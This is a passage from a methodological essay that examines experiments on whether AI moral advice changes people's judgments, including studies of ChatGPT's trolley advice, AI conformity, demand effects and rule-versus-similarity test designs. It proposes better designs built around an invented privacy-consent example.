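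The arguments may still have convinced some people. Suppose a bare recommendation to push would win over 50 people out of 100. Adding an argument might put off ten of them, who now notice how weak the case is, and convince ten others who would have ignored a bare recommendation. The total would still be 50, but some of those people would have changed their minds because of the argument. This is a realistic possibility, since Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons put people off.

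People's own reports can't establish whether the reasons influenced them. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, those who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers hadn't moved significantly further than those of people who read no reasons.

The footbridge dilemma also makes it hard for an argument to add anything. Anyone who reads it can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible, so people in the verdict-only groups could easily supply the missing argument themselves. Krügel and colleagues thought that ChatGPT's arguments in the first experiment were well phrased but not particularly deep, and today's models may well do better. An explanation might matter more if it contained an idea that most participants hadn't thought of. In the privacy example, a learner who is told only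 that certain uses of information are wrong may never work out that the owner's agreement is what matters.

Some learners would work it out, though, just as people can learn to read medical images from correct labels alone. A verdict-only control group can therefore learn too, so testing whether the verdicts taught anything requires another group that sees the cases without advice.

Neither of the experiments by Krügel and colleagues had a group that received no advice, so they can't show how much each kind of advice changed people's judgments. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger when they get no advice, which suggests that the advice to push had a larger effect than the advice against it.

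Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether anyone wanted a way out. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some indirect support. It reports a similar experiment in Japan that, unlike theirs, included answers without advice. Without advice, 50.5% of people approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice changed judgments about the switch, where people were evenly divided, but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the stranger.

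People who are torn may be glad to have someone else decide, but they should also be the easiest to persuade with a good argument. Ikeda's result therefore fits both explanations.

### One dilemma, one sitting

Participants in the follow-up judged only the dilemma they had just read advice about, and nobody tested them again later. The arguments may therefore have taught them something that the experiment could not detect.

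Suppose the argument against the push was that it uses the stranger as a tool to stop the trolley. Someone who understood this might still approve of pulling the switch, because the person on the other track isn't being used to save anyone. The trolley would miss the five even if that track were empty. Someone who had only gathered that ChatGPT opposes sacrificing people would disapprove in both cases. The two would give the same answer about the footbridge, and the experiment would count both as having followed the advice. Asking them about the switch, without advice, would tell them apart. The first experiment used both dilemmas, but each participant saw only one.

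A later test could also change the comparison between arguments and bare verdicts. In Utech's experiment, the benefit of hearing reasons became clear only at the later test, among children who had at first judged by damage. If adults are similar, an immediate test is least likely to show what an argument adds. The advice may sway everyone at first, and the argument may help some people keep the new view after they have forgotten the advice.

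The effect of the advice itself may not last either. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that a robot's advice shifted participants' choices, but people often went back toward their original preferences when they received different input.

### Dropping people who forgot the advice

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for their first experiment but analysed only 767 (41%). They excluded everyone who couldn't correctly say who had advised them and which side the advice had taken. They had announced this rule in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it to get better results. But people answered these questions after reading the advice and making their judgment, and both could have affected who passed.

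Suppose, for example, that the advice has no influence. Two hundred people read advice to push the stranger and another 200 read advice not to, and 100 in each group approve of pushing. By the end, some have forgotten the advice and assume it matched their own opinion, so 50% of those who agree with the advice pass the questions, but only 30% of those who disagree do.

Among those who read advice to push, 50 people who approve and 30 who disapprove remain, so approval is 62.5%. Among those who read the opposite advice, the numbers are reversed, so approval is 37.5%. The analysis would show a 25-point difference, although the advice changed nobody's mind. It would also keep 40% of the participants, about the same share as in the real experiment.

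The finding that people underestimate the advice's influence is even more vulnerable to this problem. Everyone in this example could truthfully say they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they report would still differ by 25 points between the two groups. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that people didn't know how much the advice had influenced them.

Exclusions alone almost certainly don't explain the main result. If the advice had no effect, exclusions could produce a 54-point difference only if people who agreed with the advice passed more than three times as often as those who disagreed. Half of all participants would also have to approve of pushing the stranger before reading any advice, and most studies find much less approval than that. Landes and colleagues provide even better evidence, because they excluded only 25 of 688 people in their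 experiment on reasons and measured each person's judgment before and after the advice.

The size of the effect is more doubtful. Ikeda, who reports no exclusions of this kind, found no effect on the footbridge dilemma. The exclusions may have exaggerated the effect, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. Ikeda's participants were Japanese, the advice came from a newer model, and the analysis included people who hadn't read the advice properly, which would have diluted any effect.

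The advice may also have affected who stayed in the follow-up. The results include 681 people who had read advice to push and 588 who had read advice not to. If the researchers had assigned people to the two kinds of advice with equal probability and kept everyone, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. The paper doesn't report how many people they recruited, so readers can't check how many dropped out of each group.

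The comparison between arguments and bare verdicts could also be biased. A one-line recommendation is easy to remember, while a longer answer takes some attention, so the people who passed after reading an argument may have been more careful readers, on average, than those who passed after reading a bare verdict. The comparison would then understate the arguments' influence if careful readers are harder to sway, or exaggerate it if they are easier to sway with a good argument.

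The safest solution is to compare everyone in the groups they were originally assigned to, including people who forgot the advice. This will usually make the effect look smaller, but it preserves the main advantage of random assignment, which is that the groups differ only by chance before the advice. Researchers can still remove careless participants with an attention check before the advice. They could also let people reread the advice as often as they need to, and require them to answer questions about it correctly before they judge the dilemma. That would keep everyone in the study, but it would draw attention to the advice and might produce a demand effect.

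### Why credit the same words to two advisers?

If the follow-up had credited all its advice to ChatGPT, the arguments might have failed because people don't respond to moral arguments, or because they don't respond to moral arguments from a machine. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Participants read moral judgments and justifications written by humans and by older language models, and were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

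The participants in that study guessed who had written each text and were right only about two-thirds of the time. Believing that a text came from an AI may have made them disagree with it. Or they may have disagreed first and then decided that no human would say such a thing, a possibility that the study's 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, also raises. A researcher can separate these explanations by assigning each text's label at random and keeping the words the same, as Krügel and colleagues did, so that any difference between the groups must come from the label.

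The label seems to matter less than the guessing study would suggest. In the follow-up, arguments added nothing under either label, so distrust of machines can't be the main reason the arguments failed. In the first experiment, the advice had nearly the same effect under both labels, although in the footbridge dilemma ChatGPT was somewhat less influential than the moral advisor (p = 0.054, just short of statistical significance). Landes and colleagues attributed identical advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. People rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both about equally.

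In another of their experiments, an AI gave some people sensible answers to questions about everyday problems and gave others nonsense, such as advice to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. The people who got nonsense rated the AI far lower. But when it then gave them a normal-sounding answer to a moral dilemma, they followed it about as much as the people who had received sensible advice.

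In the verdict-only control, people also followed advice that offered no reasons, so they may be willing to defer to almost any adviser that sounds competent. Their apparent indifference to who gives the advice therefore doesn't establish that they judge it on its merits.

Labels may also work less well on long answers than on short ones. Participants in the study by Garcia and colleagues used length, typing errors and words like "I" as clues to whether a human had written a text. A bare recommendation contains very few of these clues, but several fluent paragraphs attributed to a moral advisor might make participants suspect a chatbot. An experimenter could ask everyone at the end who they think wrote the advice, and report the answers for each group without excluding people who guessed wrong.

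## Spoken and written answers after hearing an AI: conformity and demand effects

People sometimes tell a group what it wants to hear and then write down what they really think. If someone agrees with an AI aloud but disagrees on paper, they were probably only going along with it. Yana Venerina and colleagues, at the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, used this idea in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s procedure, in which people answered easy questions after several actors had all given the same wrong answer.

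The 165 participants judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window, which will knock someone off the ledge outside. A control group of 41 judged the dilemmas without hearing anyone's opinion. Another 41 each joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants. The actors answered aloud in a fixed order, and the real participant always answered after the first four. On 12 critical dilemmas the actors all gave an answer that went against common moral norms, and on the other six they gave a conventional one.

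For the last two groups, an "AI" replaced the actors. A researcher played recordings of a synthetic voice, and participants believed that an autonomous system was working through the same dilemmas. One group of 41 people heard only the answers, and the other group of 42 also heard a sentence or two of reasoning, for example that one option does less harm because more people survive. With recordings, everyone hears the same words, which a live chatbot can't guarantee. But participants couldn't question the voice or ask it to explain further, as they could with a real chatbot.

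Each participant answered every dilemma aloud and then again on an individual form.

| What participants heard | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the human majority got people to say things they didn't believe, while the AI's reasons changed their moral judgments.

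### Is a form handed to the experimenter private?

A large gap between spoken and written answers is good evidence of insincere agreement, but a small gap fits sincere agreement, deference and indifference equally well. The group that heard the AI's bare answers had the smallest gap, and Venerina and colleagues think those participants mostly kept to their own opinions. So people whom the AI hardly influenced also gave matching answers.

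The form was also less private than it sounds. It hid participants' answers from the actors, but Venerina and colleagues don't say who read the forms or whether they carried names. Moving from speech to paper removed six listeners for people on the video call, but only the AI for people who had heard the AI. One of the latter said in an interview that a crowd might judge you, and asked what an AI was going to do. If these participants were agreeing with the AI to please the researchers, they had the same motive when they filled in the form, so their spoken and written answers would match.

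The agreement effect would remain even if participants answered on a perfectly private form. Psychologists have long distinguished between conforming to be accepted by a group and conforming because the group's answers seem to be evidence about what is right. Privacy removes only the first reason. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons said that it knew more about morality than they did, and someone who believes that has good reason to copy its answer even in private. Another had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the people in the story were in the same position, which made saving five seem defensible. This participant may have understood something new about the case, but both participants would have written the same answers they gave aloud.

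A better design would vary whether the experimenter knows who gave each answer. After hearing the AI's verdict, half the participants could hand the experimenter a signed form, and the other half could submit their answers under an untraceable random code. If the signed forms agree with the AI more often, the difference measures how much people were performing for the experimenter. The same comparison would work with a human majority's verdict in place of the AI's.

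### What the conformity index measures

A more basic problem with the experiment is that its index may run in the wrong direction. The index is the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, apparently on a scale from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). According to Venerina and colleagues, the predicted answers came from the control group. But the AI and the actors were supposed to contradict the control group on the critical dilemmas.

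Suppose the control group rates pushing a man off a bridge at 2, and the AI says that pushing him is absolutely necessary. A participant who ignores the AI and answers 2 is at distance zero from the control group, while one who gives in and answers 5 is at distance three. On this definition a low number means independence, so the ranking in the table is reversed, and the bare AI changes people's answers the most.

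Venerina and colleagues probably measured the distance from the scripted answers and described it badly. The interviews support this, since people who heard bare answers tended to dismiss the AI as a "soulless machine" that needed more training, while people who heard reasons described it as a guide. However, the literal definition would explain the human group's low score if the index came from the written forms, because those participants often contradicted the majority on paper, so their written answers should have been close to the control group's. It is unclear whether the index uses spoken or written answers, and the difference matters a great deal for this group.

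It is also unclear which position the AI argued for. Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as deontological, meaning they followed rules such as not killing, but later conclude that the AI's reasoning made people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Publishing the script of the 18 answers would make the AI's position clear.

If the index does mean what they say, reasons increased conformity, because the AI with reasons scored significantly lower than the AI without them. The claim that an AI with reasons is as influential as a human majority is much weaker. It is based on a difference of 0.11 that wasn't statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.15, the majority could have been more influential by as much as 0.4, which is larger than the gap between the AI with reasons and the AI without.

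Venerina and colleagues also expected that disagreeing with a group or an AI would cause inner conflict. But participants' moods worsened by about the same amount in every condition, including the control, and ratings of mental effort didn't differ significantly between the conditions where participants heard other opinions. This is a little surprising if people on the video call were contradicting their own beliefs more than half the time.

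### Why might reasons matter here but not with ChatGPT?

Krügel and colleagues found that arguments did not add to ChatGPT's influence on judgments about the footbridge dilemma. In the Sberbank study, however, reasons had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.25. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the conflict between the two results, even though the Sberbank groups were small.

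The strangeness of the AI's answers seems the best explanation. On two-thirds of the dilemmas, the voice at Sberbank endorsed something most people reject. Without an explanation it would sound broken, and several participants thought it was. A sentence about minimising harm would at least show that the answer wasn't a malfunction. ChatGPT gave its advice once, on a dilemma where both answers are familiar, so it didn't need to give a reason to seem credible. If this is right, the reasons at Sberbank restored the AI's credibility without necessarily teaching anyone anything about ethics.

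An experimenter could test this by having the AI begin with either strange or conventional answers and then give everyone the same advice on dilemmas that divide people evenly. If credibility is the explanation, reasons should add much more after the strange answers than after the conventional ones.

Other differences could matter too. Participants at Sberbank heard the AI reason about many dilemmas, so they had a chance to pick up its way of thinking, while those who read ChatGPT's advice saw a single argument. The Sberbank participants also heard a voice instead of reading text, and they had to reply aloud. The exclusions in the ChatGPT experiment may also have affected the results.

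The two experiments also measured influence differently. Krügel and colleagues compared people who had read opposite advice, so anything that made everyone more willing to push the stranger would cancel out. In the Sberbank experiment, the AI's answers all came from one script. Hearing reasons might make people more willing to consider unusual answers, which the index would count as conformity. Giving half the participants an AI that argues for the conventional answers would separate this effect from conformity, much as Utech trained children in both directions.

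### Demand effects and how to control them

A participant who hears an AI's answer to every dilemma before giving their own will probably guess that the researchers want to know whether people follow it. Some will then follow it to be helpful and others will resist it to show their independence, and in both cases their answers are poor evidence of what they think.

Researchers most often deal with demand effects by hiding the hypothesis. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes a study of racial attitudes that told participants it was about "people and places in the news" and added unrelated questions. In the privacy example, an experimenter could mix the consent cases with stories about broken promises and late trains, and tell participants the study is about how people read short stories.

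A later survey that seems unrelated hides the connection to the AI better. For example, participants might read the AI's verdicts on Monday and get an invitation on Thursday, apparently from a different research team, to judge some situations at work. They would then have no obvious reason to connect these cases with the AI. Mummolo and Peterson mention a milder version, in which researchers saved a key question for the last of several surveys so that people wouldn't feel they had to keep their opinions consistent. Making the second survey seem unrelated usually requires deception, and researchers lose everyone who ignores the second invitation.

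Anonymous answers are easier to arrange, but it is less clear that they help. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share with another, some experiments have found that people give different amounts when nobody can trace their choice, while at least one found little difference. One economist has suggested that elaborate promises of anonymity can create a demand effect, because participants may infer that the experimenter expects them to behave badly when unobserved. An experimenter studying moral advice should therefore make anonymity routine and avoid announcing it just before the key question.

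None of these precautions shows how much demand is left. To measure it, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, add more of it. They tell some participants that the researchers expect higher answers than people would normally give, and tell others that the researchers expect lower ones. If any demand already in the experiment is weaker than these hints, the average answer without demand must lie between the two groups' averages.

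Suppose an experimenter compares people who read the AI's explanations with people who see only its verdicts, and scores both groups on ten conflict cases. Half of each group reads "We expect participants to agree with the AI more than they normally would", and the other half reads the same sentence with "less". The group with explanations averages 7.4 after the "more" hint and 6.7 after the "less" hint, and the verdict-only group averages 5.8 and 5.2. If demand lowered scores in the explanation group and raised them in the verdict-only group, the true benefit of explanations could be as large as 7.4 − 5.2 = 2.2 cases. If it did the reverse, the benefit could be as small as 6.7 − 5.8 = 0.9. Even the smaller figure is above zero, so demand no stronger than the hints couldn't account for the whole benefit.

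The hint should mention agreement with the AI but not consent, because naming consent would give the verdict-only group the principle it had to work out for itself.

de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks from economics with about 19,000 participants. Weak hints, which only stated what the researchers expected, pulled answers apart by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Strong hints asked participants to do the researchers "a favor", and pulled answers apart by 0.6 standard deviations on average and more than 1 in the most sensitive task. Demand in a typical study is probably closer to the weak hints. Twenty explanations that all mention consent may be a stronger hint than one sentence in the instructions, though, so a cautious experimenter would run both versions.

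Mummolo and Peterson found even less cause for worry. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, they said they expected people to choose articles from news outlets friendly to their own party. Telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it afterwards, but it didn't increase the effects being studied. When the researchers also offered a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis, one effect grew by 14 percentage points and another by about 5 among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company, whose members seemed less attentive.

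They conclude that most people can't produce a demand effect even if they want to. In a typical survey experiment, each person sees only one version of a story, so to help the researchers they would have to imagine the other version and work out which way the answers should differ. Helping is much easier in an experiment on AI advice, because participants can give the AI's answer. The experiment at Sberbank also had a researcher in contact with participants, and subtle cues from researchers are the traditional source of demand effects in laboratories. These results are therefore more reassuring about online surveys than about experiments where people answer aloud after hearing an AI speak.

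*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its three experiments had 2,252 participants in total, and one used a moral dilemma. In that experiment, people who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected but showed no sign of changing their moral judgments.

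*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* covers 252 results from 52 studies. Telling participants what the researchers expected shifted their answers in that direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 in the expected direction to a shift of 0.46 against it. The average is therefore an unreliable guide to any one experiment. In some experiments, demand might hide real moral learning, because participants who feel steered push back.

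The economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, think good design is usually enough and recommend bounding demand effects when doubts remain. In experiments on moral advice, some doubt will usually remain because the AI has already given participants one of the possible answers.

### Invented feedback about people's values

An experiment at Duke University on who should receive a donated kidney illustrates how demand effects could look like moral influence. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, then gave them a randomly assigned assessment of their moral values and said it came from an AI. Participants then chose between two possible recipients in 20 pairs. Compared with people who received no AI assessment, those told that they would care more about life expectancy favoured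 patients who were likely to live longer.

The participants may have believed the assessment and tried to live up to it. But they may also have thought the researchers wanted to see it confirmed. Someone who has just read that she cares about life expectancy, and must then choose between patients with different life expectancies, can easily guess which choice would confirm the assessment.

Chan and colleagues also found a stronger effect when the assessment came from "expert psychologists". This fits the first explanation, because people may trust a psychologist's opinion of their character more than a machine's. It fits the demand explanation equally well, because in a psychology experiment the psychologists sound like the people running the study, so a participant who wants to please the researchers has more reason to confirm the assessment.

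To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could move the kidney choices to a survey that seems unrelated to the assessment. People who had come to see themselves as caring about life expectancy should still favour the patients likely to live longer, while those who had only been playing along should choose much as the control group does. The experimenter could then bound any remaining demand effect by hinting to some participants that they are expected to favour these patients and to others that they are expected not to. Neither result would be evidence of moral understanding, since the assessment contained no reason why life expectancy should matter.

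### What happens when the advice changes?

Chad Tossell and colleagues used counter-advice, meaning later advice in the opposite direction, in the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 41 US military cadets worked with a robot assistant and 21 worked with a human assistant. Afterwards they faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The options that killed more civilians killed fewer people overall.

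After the cadets chose an option, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of them changed their answers. The same assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Only about six of the 32 cadets who had ignored the first advice responded to the second. Robot and human assistants had similar effects.

If the first advice had given the cadets a firm grasp of why total deaths matter, more of them should have defended their new answers. Only one of the 30 cadets finished closer to the first advice than they had started. Tossell and colleagues describe a lasting change because 14 cadets didn't return to their original choice, but nearly all of those 14 ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start. The first advice had almost no lasting effect, and the last advice moved some cadets past their starting point.

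The cadets weren't necessarily just obeying. Many had favoured civilians from the start, so the second recommendation may have reminded them of something they already believed. Several wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't, a real reason that they didn't need the assistant to supply. Very few wrote that they were just following the assistant, though others may have done so without admitting it.

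The order of the advice also limits the conclusion. Every cadet heard advice about total deaths first and civilians second, and nobody answered a third time without new advice. Even without it, some might have returned to their earlier answer. An experimenter could fix both problems by randomising the order and asking a comparison group to reconsider without a second recommendation. Demand effects need a separate check, because when the same adviser reverses its advice and the experimenter repeats the question, the obvious guess is that the experimenter wants to see another change.

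In the privacy example, the AI could first judge cases by consent and then announce that hospital uses are wrong even when patients agree. A learner who understood why consent matters might accept this reversal after hearing a good argument, but should be able to object if the AI gives no reason for it.

### Warning people that the AI is biased

A warning gives people a reason to distrust the AI without offering a rival opinion. A team from Cornell University and elsewhere tested warnings in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a Ukrainian news report, 2,500 people wrote about political questions with help from an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts.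 The writers' own opinions moved toward the AI's side, more than when people read similar suggestions as static text.

Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. The researchers told people to be careful, either before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman of Cornell.

This makes a simple demand effect unlikely. A researcher who warns people about a biased AI more or less tells them to resist it. Participants who wanted to please the researchers should have kept their original opinions, or at least changed them less. The warning works somewhat like a hint from de Quidt and colleagues that points away from the expected result.

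This doesn't show that the writers had learned anything about the death penalty, since they may have been reluctant to disown sentences they had just put in their essays. A general warning is also hard to act on because it doesn't identify which suggestions are slanted, and a person who could spot them might not need the warning.

An experiment on moral learning could use that last difficulty. The privacy training could include planted errors, and afterward the experimenter could tell everyone that some of the AI's verdicts were mistaken and ask which ones. A learner who understood the point about consent should pick out the errors, while one who had only absorbed the AI's pattern would have to guess.

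## Builders and Diggers: new cases where the rule and surface similarity disagree

People who know a rule can still judge a new case by its resemblance to an old one. The psychologists Allen and Brooks found this in 1991 with drawings of imaginary animals. They told participants that an animal is a "Builder" if it has at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots), and that any other animal is a "Digger". Anyone who applied this rule carefully would classify every animal correctly.

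Participants practised the rule on eight training animals and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal was a copy of one training animal with spots added or removed. This change put half of the new animals in the opposite category from the animals they resembled and left the other half in the same category.

| Training animal | New animal | Category under the rule | Category of the animal it resembles |
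|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs, round body, spots | Two legs, round body, no spots | Digger | Digger |
| Six legs, round body, no spots | Six legs, round body, spots | Builder | Digger |

The new animal in the first row is like a match case, and the one in the second row is like a conflict case. People made more errors on the conflict animals, took longer on them, or both.

A wrong answer on a conflict case therefore doesn't prove that a learner missed the AI's principle. She may know the principle and still condemn a hospital because the story reminds her of a case the AI condemned.

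### Were the conflict animals simply harder?

In *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) argued that the conflict animals were harder to classify for two reasons unrelated to resemblance.

One reason is the order in which people check the features. Suppose a participant looks at the legs, then the body, then the spots. If the legs and body agree, she can stop, because two features out of three settle the category. Changing the spots can't change that category, so these are all match animals. If the legs and body disagree, the spots decide the category, so these are all conflict animals. She therefore checks one more feature for every conflict animal than for any match animal.

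The other reason is that all three features pointed to the same category in two of the four new match animals, so any two features were enough to give the right answer. This was not true of any of the conflict animals.

Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students and listed the spots second in the rule, so that some animals of each kind needed two checks and some needed three. Then they compared only the new animals that needed three checks. In a second experiment, with 20 other students, the copies differed from the originals in body shape instead of spots. The table shows how often people misclassified the new animals.

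| What changed in the copy | New animals compared | Errors on match animals | Errors on conflict animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | All eight | 3% | 16% |
| Spots | Only those needing three checks | 6% | 10% |
| Body shape | Only those needing three checks | 3% | 45% |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant, but the second row's was not. During training, before they saw any copies, the students had been slower on the originals of the conflict animals. So at least part of the original effect seems to come from the animals themselves.

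However, this control left each student with only two new animals of each kind. The difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so the true difference could plausibly range from 10 points fewer errors on conflict animals to 18 points more. That range includes the 13-point difference in the first row. The experiment shows that the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked, but it doesn't rule out an effect of resemblance.

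The second experiment used closer copies. To check the resemblance, Thibaut and Gelaes briefly showed ten other people a training animal with both of its copies and asked which copy looked more like it. These people chose the copy with the changed body 76% of the time. The students in the experiment got 45% of the conflict animals wrong, even though they had the rule in front of them on a sheet of paper. Someone who went only by resemblance would have got all of them wrong, so the students as a group were using both the rule and their memory of the training animals.

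Thibaut and Gelaes conclude that the resemblance has to be almost perfect. The first experiment could rule out little, so it seems safer to say that closer resemblance produces more errors.

### Resemblance in features the rule ignores

The conflict animals shared both relevant and irrelevant features with their originals. In the second row of the first table, for example, both animals have six legs, which count toward being a Builder. Surface similarity between moral cases is narrower because it covers only irrelevant features.

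Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, tested this narrower kind of resemblance. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes two of their experiments. Participants learned the rule that an object belongs to a category if it has upside-down triangles at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. They studied 12 examples and then judged 96 new objects, half of which fitted the rule. Within each half, some objects resembled the examples in features the rule didn't mention, such as body shape, and others didn't. Anyone who judged by resemblance alone would have been right only half the time.

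People made few errors, between 5% and 9% on average. But they were faster to recognise that an object fitted the rule if it also resembled the examples. The effect remained even when the experimenters told them after every answer whether they were right. Hahn and colleagues think people can't deliberately suppress it.

So an experimenter shouldn't demand a perfect score on conflict cases as proof that someone has learned a principle. Moral learners should also have as much time as they like, since the participants who classified animals had to answer quickly. If someone still condemns the hospital after rereading the story, that answer is less likely to be a slip.

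### Building and scoring the four kinds of privacy case

In the running example, the AI condemned hospital uses without consent and accepted office uses with consent. An experimenter can write held-out cases in sets of four by changing only the setting and whether consent was given.

| Held-out case | Verdict under the stated principle | Verdict on training cases in that setting | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
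| A hospital receptionist gives a florist a patient's address without asking the patient | wrong | wrong | match |
| An office receptionist gives a florist a colleague's address because the colleague asked her to | acceptable | acceptable | match |
| A hospital receptionist gives a florist a patient's address because the patient asked her to | acceptable | wrong | conflict |
| An office receptionist gives a florist a colleague's address without asking the colleague | wrong | acceptable | conflict |

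Accuracy is the percentage of verdicts that agree with the stated principle. The score is accuracy on match cases minus accuracy on conflict cases, so a higher score means the learner relies more on the setting. A learner who judges only by consent gets 100% on both kinds of case and scores 0. A learner who judges only by setting gets 100% on match cases and 0% on conflict cases, and scores 100.

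Someone who flips a coin also has a gap of about 0, because she gets half of each kind right. The same is true of someone who calls everything wrong. The experimenter must therefore report both accuracies along with the gap.

Each kind of case should appear equally often. If the AI has made learners stricter about everything, they will do better on cases where the act is wrong and worse on cases where it is acceptable. With equal numbers, these changes should roughly cancel within the match cases and within the conflict cases.

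Suppose an experimenter compares a group that reads explanations with a verdict-only control. These figures are invented:

| Group | Match cases | Conflict cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with explanations | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Verdicts only | 88% | 50% | 38 points |

A test with only match cases would have shown a 2-point difference and missed nearly all of the effect. The conflict cases show that people who read explanations relied much less on the setting, with a gap 28 points smaller.

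The 50% in the second row could arise in several ways, which the experimenter can tell apart by looking at each person's answers separately for the two settings. If half the group worked out that consent matters and the other half judged by setting, most individuals would score close to 100% or close to 0% on conflict cases. If everyone concluded that consent matters only in hospitals, they would get the hospital conflict cases right and the office ones wrong. If everyone was guessing, individuals would score around 50% in both settings.

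A small gap with high accuracy is good evidence against judging by setting, but weaker evidence for judging by consent. Hahn and Chater (1998) point out that in rule learning generally, evidence against one account gives only limited support to its rival, because other accounts remain possible and infinitely many rules fit any finite set of cases. In the privacy cases, a learner might have noticed that somebody ends up upset whenever the AI calls an act wrong. If the held-out stories follow the same pattern, she will get every conflict case right without thinking about consent. The experimenter should list such rivals in advance and write cases that distinguish them from judging by consent, such as one where a colleague gave permission but is upset anyway.

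### Making the cases equally hard

The criticism of the animal experiments also applies to moral stories. If conflict cases were longer than match cases, or mentioned consent later, learners would do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the setting. Writing the cases in sets of four prevents much of this, if the sentence about consent is in the same place and about the same length in all four.

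Some stories are also more clear-cut than others. If a clinic sells records without permission, hides the sale and ruins a patient's career, each of these three facts suggests that it acted wrongly. A learner could overlook the missing consent and still get the case right. If stories like this appear mainly among the match cases, they will widen the gap, much as the clear-cut animals did.

Learners who have seen consent only in offices during training, where it looked like a clerk's request or a sign-up list, may fail to recognise it in a hospital, where it looks like a signature on a form. Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* (2006), found that a feature influenced people's judgments more when it looked familiar than when it looked new, even if it satisfied the rule equally well. They give the example of a student who said that a bird sings, flies and has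 feathers. An opera singer in a feather boa who takes a plane fits this description, but the student clearly meant the way a bird does these things. To avoid this problem in the privacy cases, the experimenter can describe consent in the same words in both settings ("she had asked him to").

The best protection is to reverse the training for half the participants. They would see hospital uses with consent, which the AI judges acceptable, and office uses without consent, which it judges wrong. The AI's principle stays the same, but the florist story set in a hospital with the patient's consent becomes a match case. Each story is then a match case for half the participants and a conflict case for the rest, so a hard story lowers accuracy on both kinds of case. Thibaut and Gelaes similarly used four versions of the Builder rule.

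### Asking other people which cases look alike

An experimenter shouldn't decide alone which cases resemble each other. Two stories set in hospitals may have little else in common, while a hospital story and an office story may both be about a birthday card.

Independent raters can judge surface similarity by reading each held-out case alongside one training case from each setting and choosing the training case it more closely resembles. The raters should not have gone through the training, and the experimenter should delete the sentence about consent from every story they read. Otherwise they may treat two cases as similar because consent is missing from both, and their ratings would no longer measure surface similarity. A held-out case could qualify for the test if at least three-quarters of the raters choose the training case from the same setting. The match and conflict cases should also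 have about the same average rating.

Close and loose conflict cases are both useful. In one training case, a nurse looked up a neighbour's test results out of curiosity. A close conflict case would have a nurse look up a neighbour's results because the neighbour, stuck at home, asked her to. A loose one would have a hospital cook check a visitor's allergies at the visitor's request. Someone who relies on remembered stories should make more mistakes on the close case than on the loose one, while someone who has concluded that hospital uses of personal information are wrong should get both wrong.

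Written stories may not work as well as drawings. According to Thibaut and Gelaes, Allen and Brooks found no effect of resemblance when they replaced the drawings with written lists of features. Thibaut and Gelaes suggest that this is because printed words look much alike. But Thibaut and Gelaes did find an effect when they cut the drawings into parts and scattered the parts around the screen, with errors on 17% of match animals and 32% of conflict animals. So a few distinctive details may be enough, and a story about a curious nurse has more of them than a list of features. An experimenter should still run a small trial first to check that people who see only the AI's verdicts do worse on conflict cases than on match cases.

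### What would untrained people answer?

Most adults already have opinions about privacy, so another group must read the twenty training stories without the AI's verdicts and then judge the same held-out cases.

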